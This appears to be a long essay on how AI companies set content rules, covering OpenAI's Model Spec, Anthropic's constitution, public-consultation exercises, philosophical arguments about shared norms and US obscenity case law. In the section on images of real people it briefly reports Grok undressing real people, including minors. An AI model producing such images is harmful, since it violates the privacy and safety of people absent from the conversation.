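Votes and ratings cannot settle which communities a model should refuse to please, so the companies that build models decide. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of what they decide, and both have asked the public for input. Their experience is good evidence on whether a single standard with several layers can work for a product with a very large and varied user base. It is much weaker evidence that the rules in those layers are right, or that they came from community norms.

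### How the layers work

OpenAI ranks every rule in its Model Spec and every instruction a model receives, and the higher-ranked one wins any conflict. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order since September 2025 has been, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline, where "developer" means the business customer. Suppose a business tells the model on its recipe website to discuss only cooking. The model should politely refuse a user who asks for tax advice, because the business's instruction outranks the user's. But if a user asks for a recipe in the voice of an angry chef, the model should provide it, because a user's request outranks a guideline about tone.

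Root and system rules used to share the top rank. OpenAI separated them to make clear which rules no one but OpenAI can override in any conversation. The February 2025 version of its Model Spec had already brought rules that were once outside the ranking into it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, points out that whoever holds the top rank can therefore change all the others.

OpenAI used that power in October 2025, when it added a root-level section on people's ties to the rest of the world, which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Forum moderators would have had little reason to write such a rule, because it concerns private exchanges between one person and a machine. In December OpenAI also added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse to engage in sexualised or violent role-play or help conceal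 harm.

The Spec also covers lawful requests that many people dislike. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the Spec if it first asks the user to justify the business, though some communities would surely prefer the model to lecture the user.

Anthropic's constitution has a similar structure, with absolute rules only for especially high-stakes behaviour. Anthropic supplements the constitution with more specific guidelines, which are meant never to conflict with it. *Claude's New Constitution*, a post on zenvanriel, a blog for software engineers, lists some of the defaults that business customers can adjust, and the table includes them.

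| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Mostly bans on conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the order of authority | "Hard constraints", such as never giving significant help with a bioweapons attack |
| Limits that depend on age | Extra safeguards for users under 18 | More caution if the user appears to be a child |
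| What customers can change | Tone, depth, format and point of view | Tone, length, permitted subjects, and explicit content on suitable platforms |
| What users can change | The same defaults, unless the customer's instructions prevent it | Further adjustments within the customer's limits |
| Who approves new versions | Staff from several departments | The document does not specify |

Two rival companies have settled on a short list of fixed limits and a long list of adjustable defaults. This is some evidence that the design works, but their choices are not fully independent. Each company can read the other's document, and both sell to similar customers under similar laws. The same caution applies to Mastodon servers that copied one another's rules.

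OpenAI has also tested how well its models follow the Spec. In March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. Newer models complied more often than older ones. OpenAI attributes a small part of the difference to judging older models by newer rules and the rest to real improvement. But OpenAI wrote the scenarios and graded its own models, and a few examples per rule can't show how often a model breaks that rule in ordinary use.

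Other companies are under some pressure to write down their own standards. The Wikipedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* describes a voluntary European Union code of practice whose signatories include Google and xAI as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Signatories must specify the principles their model should follow, how it ranks different instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation starts). A company could meet all four requirements with very permissive or very strict rules. xAI's chatbot Grok is known for a "Spicy mode" and looser restrictions than ChatGPT's, according to Thubron in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*.

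### What a content policy cannot see

OpenAI's Spec sets out how the model should behave, while separate usage policies cover what people do with it. The distinction matters because people can use harmless text to cause harm. For example, the model has no reason to refuse a request to write an appeal for donations to a flood charity, but the user could then commit fraud by adding his own bank details and sending it to 10,000 people. OpenAI therefore relies on monitoring and enforcement as well as on the model's behaviour.

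A 2025 experiment on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, raised the same difficulty without any fraud. Researchers broke the subreddit's rules by posting AI-written comments without disclosing that an AI wrote them. The same arguments would have been welcome from a human member. Members objected to the concealment, which inspecting the text would not have revealed.

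When a user asks a language model for a persuasive comment, the request usually doesn't show whether they will post it under a human name, submit it as homework or use it to practise for a debate. A conditional standard helps little, because people who intend to break a community's rules are the least likely to mention that community to the model. The model could remind users that some forums require disclosure, but the forum or its host would still have to enforce the rule.

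The case also shows a gap in the evidence from comment removals. Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained their classifiers on the text of comments, so the classifiers would be nearly unable to detect a norm about who or what wrote a comment, however many communities shared it.

### Who writes the rules

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec. Dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from a range of departments approve each update. OpenAI reports that people can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. That finding may be useful for drafting, but it concerns employees of one company, who probably have much else in common.

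AI companies also have different aims from communities. One of OpenAI's three goals for its Model Spec is to maintain its "license to operate". A company may forbid content because regulators, newspapers or large customers would object, even if the users in a conversation would not. Forums also have to consider outsiders, but few expect to face lawsuits in dozens of countries.

Anthropic comes closer to appealing to shared norms. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic hopes Claude will behave in a way that many people "across ethical traditions" would recognise as sensible and open-minded. This is a looser test than agreement, because a Catholic and a utilitarian might both find an answer sensible even if neither would have written it. The test also includes no way to ask these people, so Anthropic's staff have to guess what they would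 recognise as sensible.

Both companies' openness makes these choices easier to criticise. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a law professor, calls the constitution a meaningful contribution to transparency at a time when many digital companies disclose very little. He says it even covers matters a company might find awkward to discuss, such as the general precedence of Anthropic's interests over those of users, but he thinks the transparency could have been more meaningful. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi complains that the document does not settle who must approve changes to it, although he also thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend.

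### What governments and companies list

A larger comparison could show whether companies are at least concerned about the same risks. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) combined government rules from the European Union, the United States and mainland China with AI companies' policies in one list of risks. The sources were eight government frameworks and 16 policies from nine companies, according to *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety test built on the list. Researchers identified 314 types of risk in the documents by hand and grouped them into 45 categories, then 16, then 4.

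The 314 types are all those the researchers collected from these documents, so the number doesn't measure how much the documents have in common. The overlap depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides the categories, as it does with social media platforms' guidelines. The four broadest categories are system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks, and nearly any serious policy would touch on all of them.

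Two companies' policies can overlap much less on narrow types than on broad categories. Each of the 45 categories contains about seven narrow types on average. Suppose two companies each mention four of the seven in every category, and their choices are unrelated. They would agree on all 45 categories but share only about 40% of the narrow types that at least one of them mentions.

The sources also influence one another. AIR 2024 includes a comparison of Chinese companies' policies with their own government's rules. Where the two match, the company may simply be obeying the law. The sixteen policies and eight frameworks therefore represent considerably fewer than 24 independent opinions about what is dangerous.

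### Asking the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to include ordinary people's views in their standards. Anthropic's attempt, announced in 2023, used a training method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles and the model checks its own answers against them, which replaces asking people to rate thousands of answers. Anthropic took some of its original principles from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

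In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) replaced the company's list of principles with one from the public. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on how to write such lists, summarises their method. Members of the public proposed guidelines for AI behaviour and voted on them. Huang's team selected guidelines by their votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, then trained a model on those principles and evaluated it.

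*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI training with legal reasoning, reports that the model trained on the public's principles did as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own, or better. It calls this promising for more democratic methods, but warns that the process is a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. Those principles are a majority policy in the sense used earlier.

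Another possible explanation for the equal performance is that the exact principles matter little. *C3AI* noted in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution. If the wording has little effect on a model, two quite different lists could produce similar models, and we would learn little about the public's list from the experiment. The researchers also rewrote the guidelines, which left them some influence over what the public appeared to have asked for.

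OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise on the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people took part, living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. A third lived in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

Participants, who did not read the Spec, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably want different answers. For each request, they ranked four answers and gave their reasons. Three answers were meant to represent different opinions about the best response, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'.

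They agreed about 80% of the time, and especially often on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. They differed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People in the opinion surveys also differed most over some of these kinds of content, so the pattern is believable even if the percentage is rough.

The 80% figure needs a baseline, because random choices would score 50% if it counts pairs of answers. OpenAI also acknowledges that its ranking model, GPT-5, had earlier training on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement with participants may therefore come from that training rather than the Spec. OpenAI could have measured this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement had stayed near 80%, the Spec's text would explain little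 of it.

### Which answers changed the policy

OpenAI separated differences that needed only clearer wording, because participants wanted what the Spec already intended, from those that called for a change of principle. It warned beforehand that it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in its order of authority, so public opinion had the most influence over defaults and the least over fixed limits.

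The September 2025 revision of the Spec included several improvements based on the exercise. The news site LLMBase reports in *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) that OpenAI updated its guidance on political content, but did not adopt proposals on erotica or on political messages tailored to particular people. These were two of the areas where participants had disagreed most with the Spec.

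OpenAI had good reasons not to copy the survey's results into its policy. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a political message that looks harmless alone could become mass manipulation if a campaign generated a million versions. They also considered erotica without having to think about children's safety or emotional dependence. As a result, the rules on the most disputed subjects still rest on OpenAI's own estimate of the risks. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they approved of its final proposals, and it lists this as a limitation of the exercise.

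*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), shows how much disagreement the averages hid. In the same study, participants had rated short statements about what an answer should do or avoid, and could add their own. After cleaning, the researchers had about 15,000 statements for 986 requests. They released the full set, averaging 15.4 statements per request, and a shorter set with up to four highly rated, compatible statements per request.

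One request came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to know how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants favoured an answer that stated a clear moral objection to discrimination, but also one with a neutral tone that neither scolded nor applauded the user. A model would have trouble doing both. The short list omits both statements and keeps advice that is easier to combine, such as warning of the legal risks and challenging the stereotype. A company that saw only the short list would not learn that two of the participants' preferences were hard to reconcile.

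Hitzig and colleagues then used the statements to score new answers and tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the study. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores ordered 75% to 76% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking. Individual disagreements partly cancel out in a combined ranking, so a standard can suit the crowd fairly well but many of its members less well. The test was hard because all three answers to each request were versions of an answer that people already liked, so some participants may have had no strong preference.

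OpenAI suggests that later work could define several defaults for people with different values. This would bring its policy closer to the steerable models that Sorensen and colleagues described, but someone would still have to decide which values qualify.

### The adult mode that did not arrive

Erotica in ChatGPT is a useful test of a layered policy because nearly everyone involved agreed that it should be forbidden for children and that some of it should be permitted for adults. The February 2025 Model Spec, which supplied the principles for the consultation, included the principle "Don't respond with erotica or gore". In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica. He replied to critics of the decision that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral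 police of the world’*).

OpenAI planned to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026 but postponed it in March, then put it on hold indefinitely later that month. In Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson attributed the delay to other priorities and said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults". Thubron mentions worried investors, opposition from OpenAI's vice president of product policy, and a wider shift towards business customers. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, and the old restrictions still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

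These accounts contain no evidence that communities' norms changed between October and March. OpenAI announced a more permissive default when it thought the product needed one and abandoned the plan when its priorities changed. ChatGPT's behaviour would therefore have been a poor guide to society's view of erotica, because it depended on OpenAI's business decisions.

There were technical problems too. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that in tests OpenAI had trouble removing references to bestiality and incest. A policy of allowing erotica but excluding those subjects was easy to write, but the model could not reliably follow it. Relaxing a default therefore also depends on whether the model can still follow the stricter rules that remain. A forum that wants erotica without those subjects may have to wait until the model can reliably exclude them.

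OpenAI also has to work out which users are adults. Since January 2026 it has been introducing a program that predicts users' ages, and Tom's Guide reports complaints from adults whom the program classified as teenagers. Even a fairly accurate program makes many such mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and that the program is right about 90% of people in each age group. It would wrongly restrict 90 adults and treat 10 minors as adults. OpenAI could adjust the program to identify more of the minors, but it would then restrict more adults too. This is the same trade-off as between a veto and a more permissive policy, applied to individual users.

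Knowing the user's age may not be enough. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after the chatbot failed tests in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). This version is meant for teenagers, so a wrong guess about age is unlikely to explain the failures. Either the group considered the rules for teenagers too weak, or the model did not follow them.

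### Images of real people

A different kind of sexual content drew a much more uniform reaction in early 2026, when users of the social network X posted many images in which Grok had undressed real people, including some minors. According to Thubron, xAI came under enormous pressure and was threatened with legal action, some regions imposed bans, and the company had to make changes.

Neither the users' wishes nor their community's norms could have justified those images. A user who asks ChatGPT for a roast is the target of the joke, but a user who asks for an undressed photograph is usually not the person it harms, and that person has no part in the conversation. Even if a forum's members unanimously approved of such pictures, their approval would not include the views of the people pictured. Any standard built on community norms has this weakness, because votes, rules and removals mostly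 record the views of people who are present.

The reaction is some evidence that many countries share a minimum rule here. The evidence would be stronger if the governments had acted for the same reason, but one may object to the violation of privacy, another to the danger to children and a third to nudity of any kind. Governments that condemn the same images could still disagree about a nude picture of an adult who consented. Bans in some regions also do not show what other regions would have tolerated.

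The European Union has turned its objection into law. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026. A company that sells one model worldwide must either apply the European rule everywhere or make its model behave differently in Europe. If most companies choose the first option because it is simpler, people in other countries will live under the rule whether or not they share the norm behind it. Bans on images will not settle what a model may write for adults about fictional characters, a decision OpenAI has postponed.

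## Arguments for and against resting one policy on what communities share

A company whose AI model refuses to write something needs a better reason than the company's own taste. It could say that nearly every community forbids such content, which seems like a better reason because it appeals to standards that users already hold. Political philosophers have long debated reasons of this kind, but mostly when asking what entitles a state to make laws.

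### Agreement for different reasons

The philosopher John Rawls asked how people with different religions and moral views could live under the same basic rules without one group forcing its views on the others. He thought they could reach an "overlapping consensus", in which everyone accepts the same principles for one limited subject, but for different reasons. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies this idea to AI.

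The argument starts from the premise that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about morality, so a company can't expect to convince everyone that its moral theory is right. If it builds that theory into a powerful technology, it imposes its values on people who reject them. But people who disagree about morality in general may still agree on some principles for AI, and a company could follow those without imposing one group's values on another.

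A church's forum might forbid threats because its members believe every person is sacred, while a programmers' forum might forbid them because they drive away the people who answer questions. A company can rely on the two forums' agreement without their members first settling which reason is right.

Gabriel's main candidate for a worldwide consensus is human rights, which thinkers have defended from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. He wants worldwide principles as well as local ones because some societies widely support oppressive practices, decent groups with different principles still come into conflict, and AI may be hard to divide by territory.

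Even so, Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus on AI "may be premature". A real consensus would have to include people from many cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support once they had seen it in practice. He cites a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 AI ethics documents, which found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But these words meant different things in different documents. More of the documents came from companies than from any other source, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

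The norms researchers have found on Reddit do not do very well on these tests either. The macro norms come from English-language subreddits, and "no personal attacks" gives clear guidance only about the worst insults. Keeping people's support may be the hardest test. Some Mastodon administrators chose recognisable rules partly so that other servers would not cut them off. This kind of agreement is closer to a truce than to a consensus, because an administrator with no other reason for a rule might drop it once the threat had gone.

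A supporter could reply that few real laws would pass Gabriel's tests, and that a company has to adopt some policy while it waits for a better consensus. This is a fair point about threats, which communities with very different outlooks all forbid. It is much less convincing for political jokes, because communities don't agree on a rule that the company could use in the meantime.

### Thin and thick morality

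The political philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished between "thick" and "thin" morality. A thick morality belongs to a particular society and includes the details of its customs, such as which jokes are acceptable at a funeral. A thin morality contains only the few demands that different societies share.

The distinction is an argument for a shared core of rules. Someone who understands none of a forum's jokes can still recognise a death threat there. If people can recognise some wrongs without knowing the local culture, a company can forbid those wrongs everywhere and leave the rest to each community.

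Leibo and colleagues use Walzer's work to argue against searching for a core of shared norms. On their reading, people do not experience their morality as a universal part with local additions. They may feel a breach of a purely local custom as strongly as a breach of a universal norm, and they do not easily notice which of their norms other cultures share. A morality that pleased everyone would have to be thin, "if it exists at all". Leibo and colleagues even doubt that stopping AI from killing everyone is a thin goal, because people disagree about whether to spend money on it now or on something else, such as caring for the sick.

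That example conflates a prohibition with a budget decision. Two people can agree that a model should never help with mass murder and still disagree about how much to spend on safety research. A content policy consists mostly of rules about what to write, so it needs agreement on prohibitions more than on spending. Even if people can't tell which of their own norms are universal, researchers can find out by comparing groups, as Jiang and colleagues did when they asked people in eight countries to judge the same harms.

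A more serious objection is that the norms everyone shares would be too few to settle most requests. On Reddit, the macro norms account for only about three in ten removals. Gabriel finds the same difficulty with human rights. Most people accept negative rights, which forbid harming others, but these rule out only certain actions. Positive rights, such as those to health care and education, would give designers more guidance but have much less support in practice.

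If someone asks a model for a eulogy for a father who drank heavily, rules against threats and slurs don't help it decide whether to mention the drinking. A supporter can answer that criminal law also leaves most of daily life undecided but is still useful. This defends the shared core as a set of fixed limits, but the company still needs some other basis for its defaults. For the eulogy, it could have the model ask the user.

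### When communities agree on a bad rule

Agreement shows what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of things that are wrong. Leibo and colleagues give the example of slavery, which many societies once considered appropriate. They also point out that a norm against discussing politics can protect an authoritarian government by hiding how unpopular it is. The common norm against criticising moderators may similarly protect those in charge, though much less is at stake.

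Gabriel lists several reasons not to treat people's preferences as a guide to what is right. People may want things that harm them, and some want others to suffer. Many have preferences about other people's private lives, including their sexuality. Those who have had few opportunities may learn to expect little and ask for less than they deserve.

Agreement within an online community can also be misleading, because people who dislike the norms can leave. Suppose a forum has 100 members, and 20 of them object to jokes about their religion. If 15 of the 20 leave, the share of members who object falls from 20% to about 6%. The forum looks more united, though nobody has changed their mind. A company that counted the remaining members' votes would take this as evidence of consent, even though it came from driving people out.

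The same mistake can also appear in many communities. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that both software and human moderators are more likely to flag posts in African American English as offensive. Another study they cite found that drag queens' posts often get high toxicity scores for words used affectionately. If hundreds of forums remove such posts for the same bad reason, the number of forums doesn't strengthen the case for removing them.

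The best reply is to treat agreement as evidence and test each norm separately. Gabriel discusses one possible test, Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing what they will believe or what position they will have in society, so they have no reason to favour their own group. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and would want to rule out actions that benefit nobody. A ban on threats should pass this test because anyone might turn out to be the target, but a ban on criticising moderators probably would not, because most people would turn out to be ordinary members.

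In practice, company staff would have to imagine what people behind the veil would choose, and they might imagine people much like themselves. Evidence from communities can reveal what they have missed. If staff think a rule would suit everyone but most communities reject it, they have reason to reconsider it. They may still keep the rule, but they should be able to explain why the communities are wrong.

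### A chatbot that moderates itself

Leibo and colleagues argue that a single standard would be a mistake even if communities' norms were good. A chatbot has to moderate its own output, and what is appropriate depends on the setting. They expect a model with one standard for everything to become a "lowest common denominator" that tries to please too many audiences and satisfies none.

One reason they give for chatbots' tendency towards bland, corporate language is that people can take a chatbot's words as its owner's own, whereas a social media platform only sets rules for other people's speech. AI companies therefore have reason to adopt stricter rules, similar to those for employees who represent a company in public. The people who rate answers during training may also apply the company's instructions, like jurors, instead of voting for what they like.

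The second reason is that a chatbot has only the information it is given, while the user also knows who they are, why they are asking and who else is reading. Leibo and colleagues suggest giving the chatbot more information, such as the type of app, the user's region and any holidays that day. They are more cautious about age, race and gender, because this information is private and might lead a model to discriminate.

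The user's choice of app can provide much of this information. In one of their examples, a phone has a blue icon labelled "Tech Support" and a red one labelled "Comedy Writing Assistant", and both apps use the same language model. By opening the comedy app, the user accepts that the answers may contain jokes, without having to reveal anything about themselves.

Their larger proposal is to decentralise post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. One company would supply a base model, and communities and app developers would adapt copies of it with instructions, examples or further training. A comedy app for a religiously conservative country could then behave differently from one for a secular country, and people could choose the version they preferred.

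Leibo and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Teaching a model a community's norms takes work, which each member may leave to the others. Switching to another community may be too hard for people whose friends are all in their current one. A coordinated group can also teach a model bad behaviour, as users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a model could learn new norms continually but start using them only after safety tests.

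The proposal still requires some universal limits. The base model's provider would be responsible for "fundamental safety, ethical, and legal safeguards", and governments could set further standards. Leibo and colleagues don't list these safeguards, and they leave open whether the provider should stop an extremist social network from instructing its model to deny the Holocaust. They think the answer will depend on the circumstances and the law, and suggest that members of the public could help write the policy.

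This makes Leibo and colleagues' view more compatible with layered standards such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's than their opposition to a single standard suggests. The main disagreement is over who controls the behaviour that is not fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which defaults a customer may change, while Leibo and colleagues would give communities much more freedom to retrain the model. That freedom would help both a drag forum whose jokes the default model refuses to write and the extremist network.

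### From posts to answers

Anyone who bases a model's policy on forum norms also assumes that the model should not write what communities will not let their members post. Whether that assumption holds depends on why communities have the norm.

| Norm | Its purpose on a forum | In a private chat with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Don't post just to say thanks | Keeps discussions short for later readers | There are no later readers |
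| No personal anecdotes | Keeps unsupported stories from crowding out evidence | The user's story may help the model to answer |
| Stay on topic | Lets people find the subject they came for | The user chooses the subject |
| No advertising | Saves many readers from adverts they did not ask for | The user may want an advert, but may also send it to many people |
| No personal attacks | Protects the target and other members | The user may be the willing target, or may send the attack to somebody else |

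The first three norms protect a large group of readers, so they lose most of their purpose in a private chat. The norm against anecdotes has a counterpart there, because a language model has had no childhood or holidays and would have to invent any story about its own. But the objection to inventing one is that it would be dishonest, not that it would crowd out evidence.

Whether the norms against advertising and personal attacks should apply to a text depends on where it goes next, and a model usually lacks that information. The same insulting verse could be a birthday joke between old friends or part of a campaign against a schoolmate. A model that refused all such verses would apply the forum's rule whether or not anyone needed its protection.

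A model also creates risks that no single forum member does. One is that it can repeat the same mistake across many conversations. If a moderator misjudges a comment, the mistake usually affects one discussion. A model that had 100 million conversations a day and misjudged one in a million would make 100 mistakes a day, and if they all had the same cause, they might keep affecting the same kind of user.

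Private conversations also lack other members who might object. Leibo and colleagues describe a man who began exchanging racist memes with a friend as a joke, each trying to shock the other. Within about six months the man had come to believe the sentiments, and he was later accused of a violent attack. Leibo and colleagues point out that a companion chatbot could have taken the friend's place, especially if its makers had designed it to reflect its user's attitudes.

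They suggest that companion chatbots should also represent the norms of wider society, for instance by mentioning that a joke may hurt people. But they are uneasy about machines correcting people's behaviour, and find the idea of a government requiring every model to teach politeness "relatively dystopian" for a liberal democracy. Writing about human rights, Gabriel cites the philosopher Henry Shue's view that rights protect people against "standard threats". If digital technology creates new threats of this kind, people may need protections they have never had to claim before, and forums' existing rules would be a poor place to look for them.

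A supporter of shared norms could respond by basing the policy on the reasons for the norms instead of the norms themselves. "Do not degrade people who have not agreed to it" applies to a chat as well as to a forum, and it allows a user to ask for a joke at their own expense. But removals and votes do not record reasons, so somebody has to work out what each norm is for. If company staff do this, the policy again depends partly on their judgement.

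### Would the strictest community govern everyone?

A veto policy is designed to give control over each kind of content to the community that is strictest about it. Other policies can have the same effect if a company cannot tell where people will read its model's output and chooses to be cautious. American courts have faced a similar problem with obscenity, which the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover.

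The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). A restaurant manager in Newport Beach and his mother opened an envelope containing five unsolicited brochures for sexually explicit books and a film, and complained to the police. The trial judge told the jury to apply the community standards of California, and the jury convicted the sender. He argued that it should have used a national standard.

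By five votes to four, the Court rejected that argument. It said that a state could punish the distribution of a work only if the work met all three parts of a test:

- the average person, applying community standards, would find that the whole work appeals to a "prurient" (shameful or morbid) interest in sex;
- it shows sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way;
- taken as a whole, it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

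The first two parts could vary from place to place. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the country was "simply too big and too diverse" for one national standard of offensiveness, and that the people of Maine or Mississippi did not have to accept what Las Vegas or New York tolerated. But the basic limits on what a state could punish were the same everywhere, and they protected works of serious value even if most people disapproved of their ideas. In the terms used here, this is a conditional standard with fixed limits, although the limits protect speech instead of forbidding it.

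The Court also considered the worry that sellers would avoid strict places rather than risk prosecution. It replied that a national standard would also suppress material, because anything that failed the national test would be lost even to places that accepted it. The majority policy in the invented example has this fault, since it bars explicit fiction even in the fiction forum.

The case also shows how uncertain the evidence of a community's standards can be. The community was an entire state. The expert on its standards had carried out a statewide survey and testified 26 times in the previous year, but he was hardly a neutral witness, since he was a police officer who specialised in obscenity.

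Local standards are harder to apply online because a person who mails a brochure chooses where it goes, while a website's owner may not know where its readers live. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 used community standards to decide which commercial web material was harmful to minors. A federal appeals court kept the law on hold because it would let "the most puritan community in any state" decide what was decent on the whole internet (the phrase is quoted in a law-journal note on *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union*).

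The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that ruling in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002), but the justices did not agree on why. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, they held by eight votes to one that using community standards did not by itself invalidate the law. Only two justices joined all of Justice Thomas's lead opinion. Thomas thought publishers who wanted to avoid strict communities could choose a medium that let them control where their material went.

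Justice O'Connor favoured a national standard for obscenity on the internet. Justice Breyer read the law as already referring to adults nationwide, since local standards would give the most puritan places a veto. Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, thought community standards would let the least tolerant places restrict everyone else on the internet. Most of the justices held only that this worry was not enough to defeat the law, so the decision does not show that the worry was unfounded.

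The Court sent the case back to the lower court and left the law on hold. The case returned in the Court's 2003 term, and the law's opponents won five to four. According to Oyez, a website on the Court's cases, Justice Kennedy's majority opinion held that there were plausible ways to protect children that would restrict less speech. One was filtering software, which families can install without changing what other people see.

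The comparison with AI is imperfect because these cases are about criminal punishment, and a chatbot's refusal to write a story carries no criminal penalty. But the justices' options closely match a company's. Thomas's answer, like a conditional standard, depends on knowing the audience. O'Connor and Breyer preferred one standard for the whole country. Filters resemble a setting that each user controls. A language model can often learn more about its audience than a website could in 2002, so it may not have to follow the strictest community's standard. This helps less if the model often misjudges the context.

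### How often a conditional standard can be wrong

We can calculate this using the five invented communities. Suppose the model misidentifies the community with probability e and, when it does, is equally likely to choose any of the other four. The number of wrong verdicts then depends on which two communities it confuses.

The ten pairs of communities have 14 disagreements in total. Each can cause a mistake in either direction, which makes 28 possible mistakes. Under the conditional standard, the model chooses each wrong community with probability e ÷ 4, so it gets 28 × e ÷ 4 = 7e of the 25 verdicts wrong on average. The majority policy always gets 4 wrong, so the conditional standard makes fewer mistakes on average when e is below 4 ÷ 7, or about 57%.

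This is a surprisingly large allowance, but it assumes that mistakes are random. People who lie about the setting usually want something that the real setting would not allow. In the example, they would all claim to be writing for the fiction forum, which allows everything except threats and slurs. If all the model's mistakes come from such lies, it gets 8e verdicts wrong, and the break-even point falls to 50%.

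But all of those mistakes let through unwanted content, which may be worse than refusing harmless content. The table shows what happens if wrongly allowing content is five times as bad as wrongly refusing it. The last row is for a case where all mistakes are equally bad, but 80% of conversations are general chat and 5% belong to each of the other four communities.

| Assumptions | The conditional standard does better if e is below |
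|---|---|
| Random mistakes, all equally bad | 57% |
| All mistakes favour the fiction forum, all equally bad | 50% |
| Random mistakes, wrongly allowing is five times as bad | 38% |
| All mistakes favour the fiction forum, wrongly allowing is five times as bad | 20% |
| Random mistakes, all equally bad, mostly general chat | 18% |

The last figure is low because the majority list already suits the general chat perfectly, so any mistake about that setting can only make things worse. In the fiction forum, by contrast, the conditional standard gets 2e verdicts wrong on average and the majority list gets two wrong, so the forum does better with the conditional standard unless the model is always mistaken. Members of these communities could therefore agree on how often the model makes mistakes and still prefer different policies.

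A model can make fewer mistakes by using the majority list when it can't identify the setting. Suppose it identifies the setting correctly half the time. If it picks at random among the wrong settings the other half, it gets 3.5 verdicts wrong on average, compared with 2 if it uses the majority list instead.

For the most dangerous content, even rare mistakes do too much harm. Suppose wrongly helping a poisoner is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing a toxicologist. The model should then help only if the chance that the user is lying is below about 1 in 1,000, and it could hardly establish that from a conversation. A fixed limit makes sense here, even though the model will refuse some honest toxicologists.

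There is little direct evidence of how often real models mistake the setting. GPT-4o's error rate in the CommunityBench tests was 16%, just below the lowest figure in the table. But the model could usually rely on the topic, and nobody was trying to mislead it. The rate could be much higher among users who could gain from a false claim.
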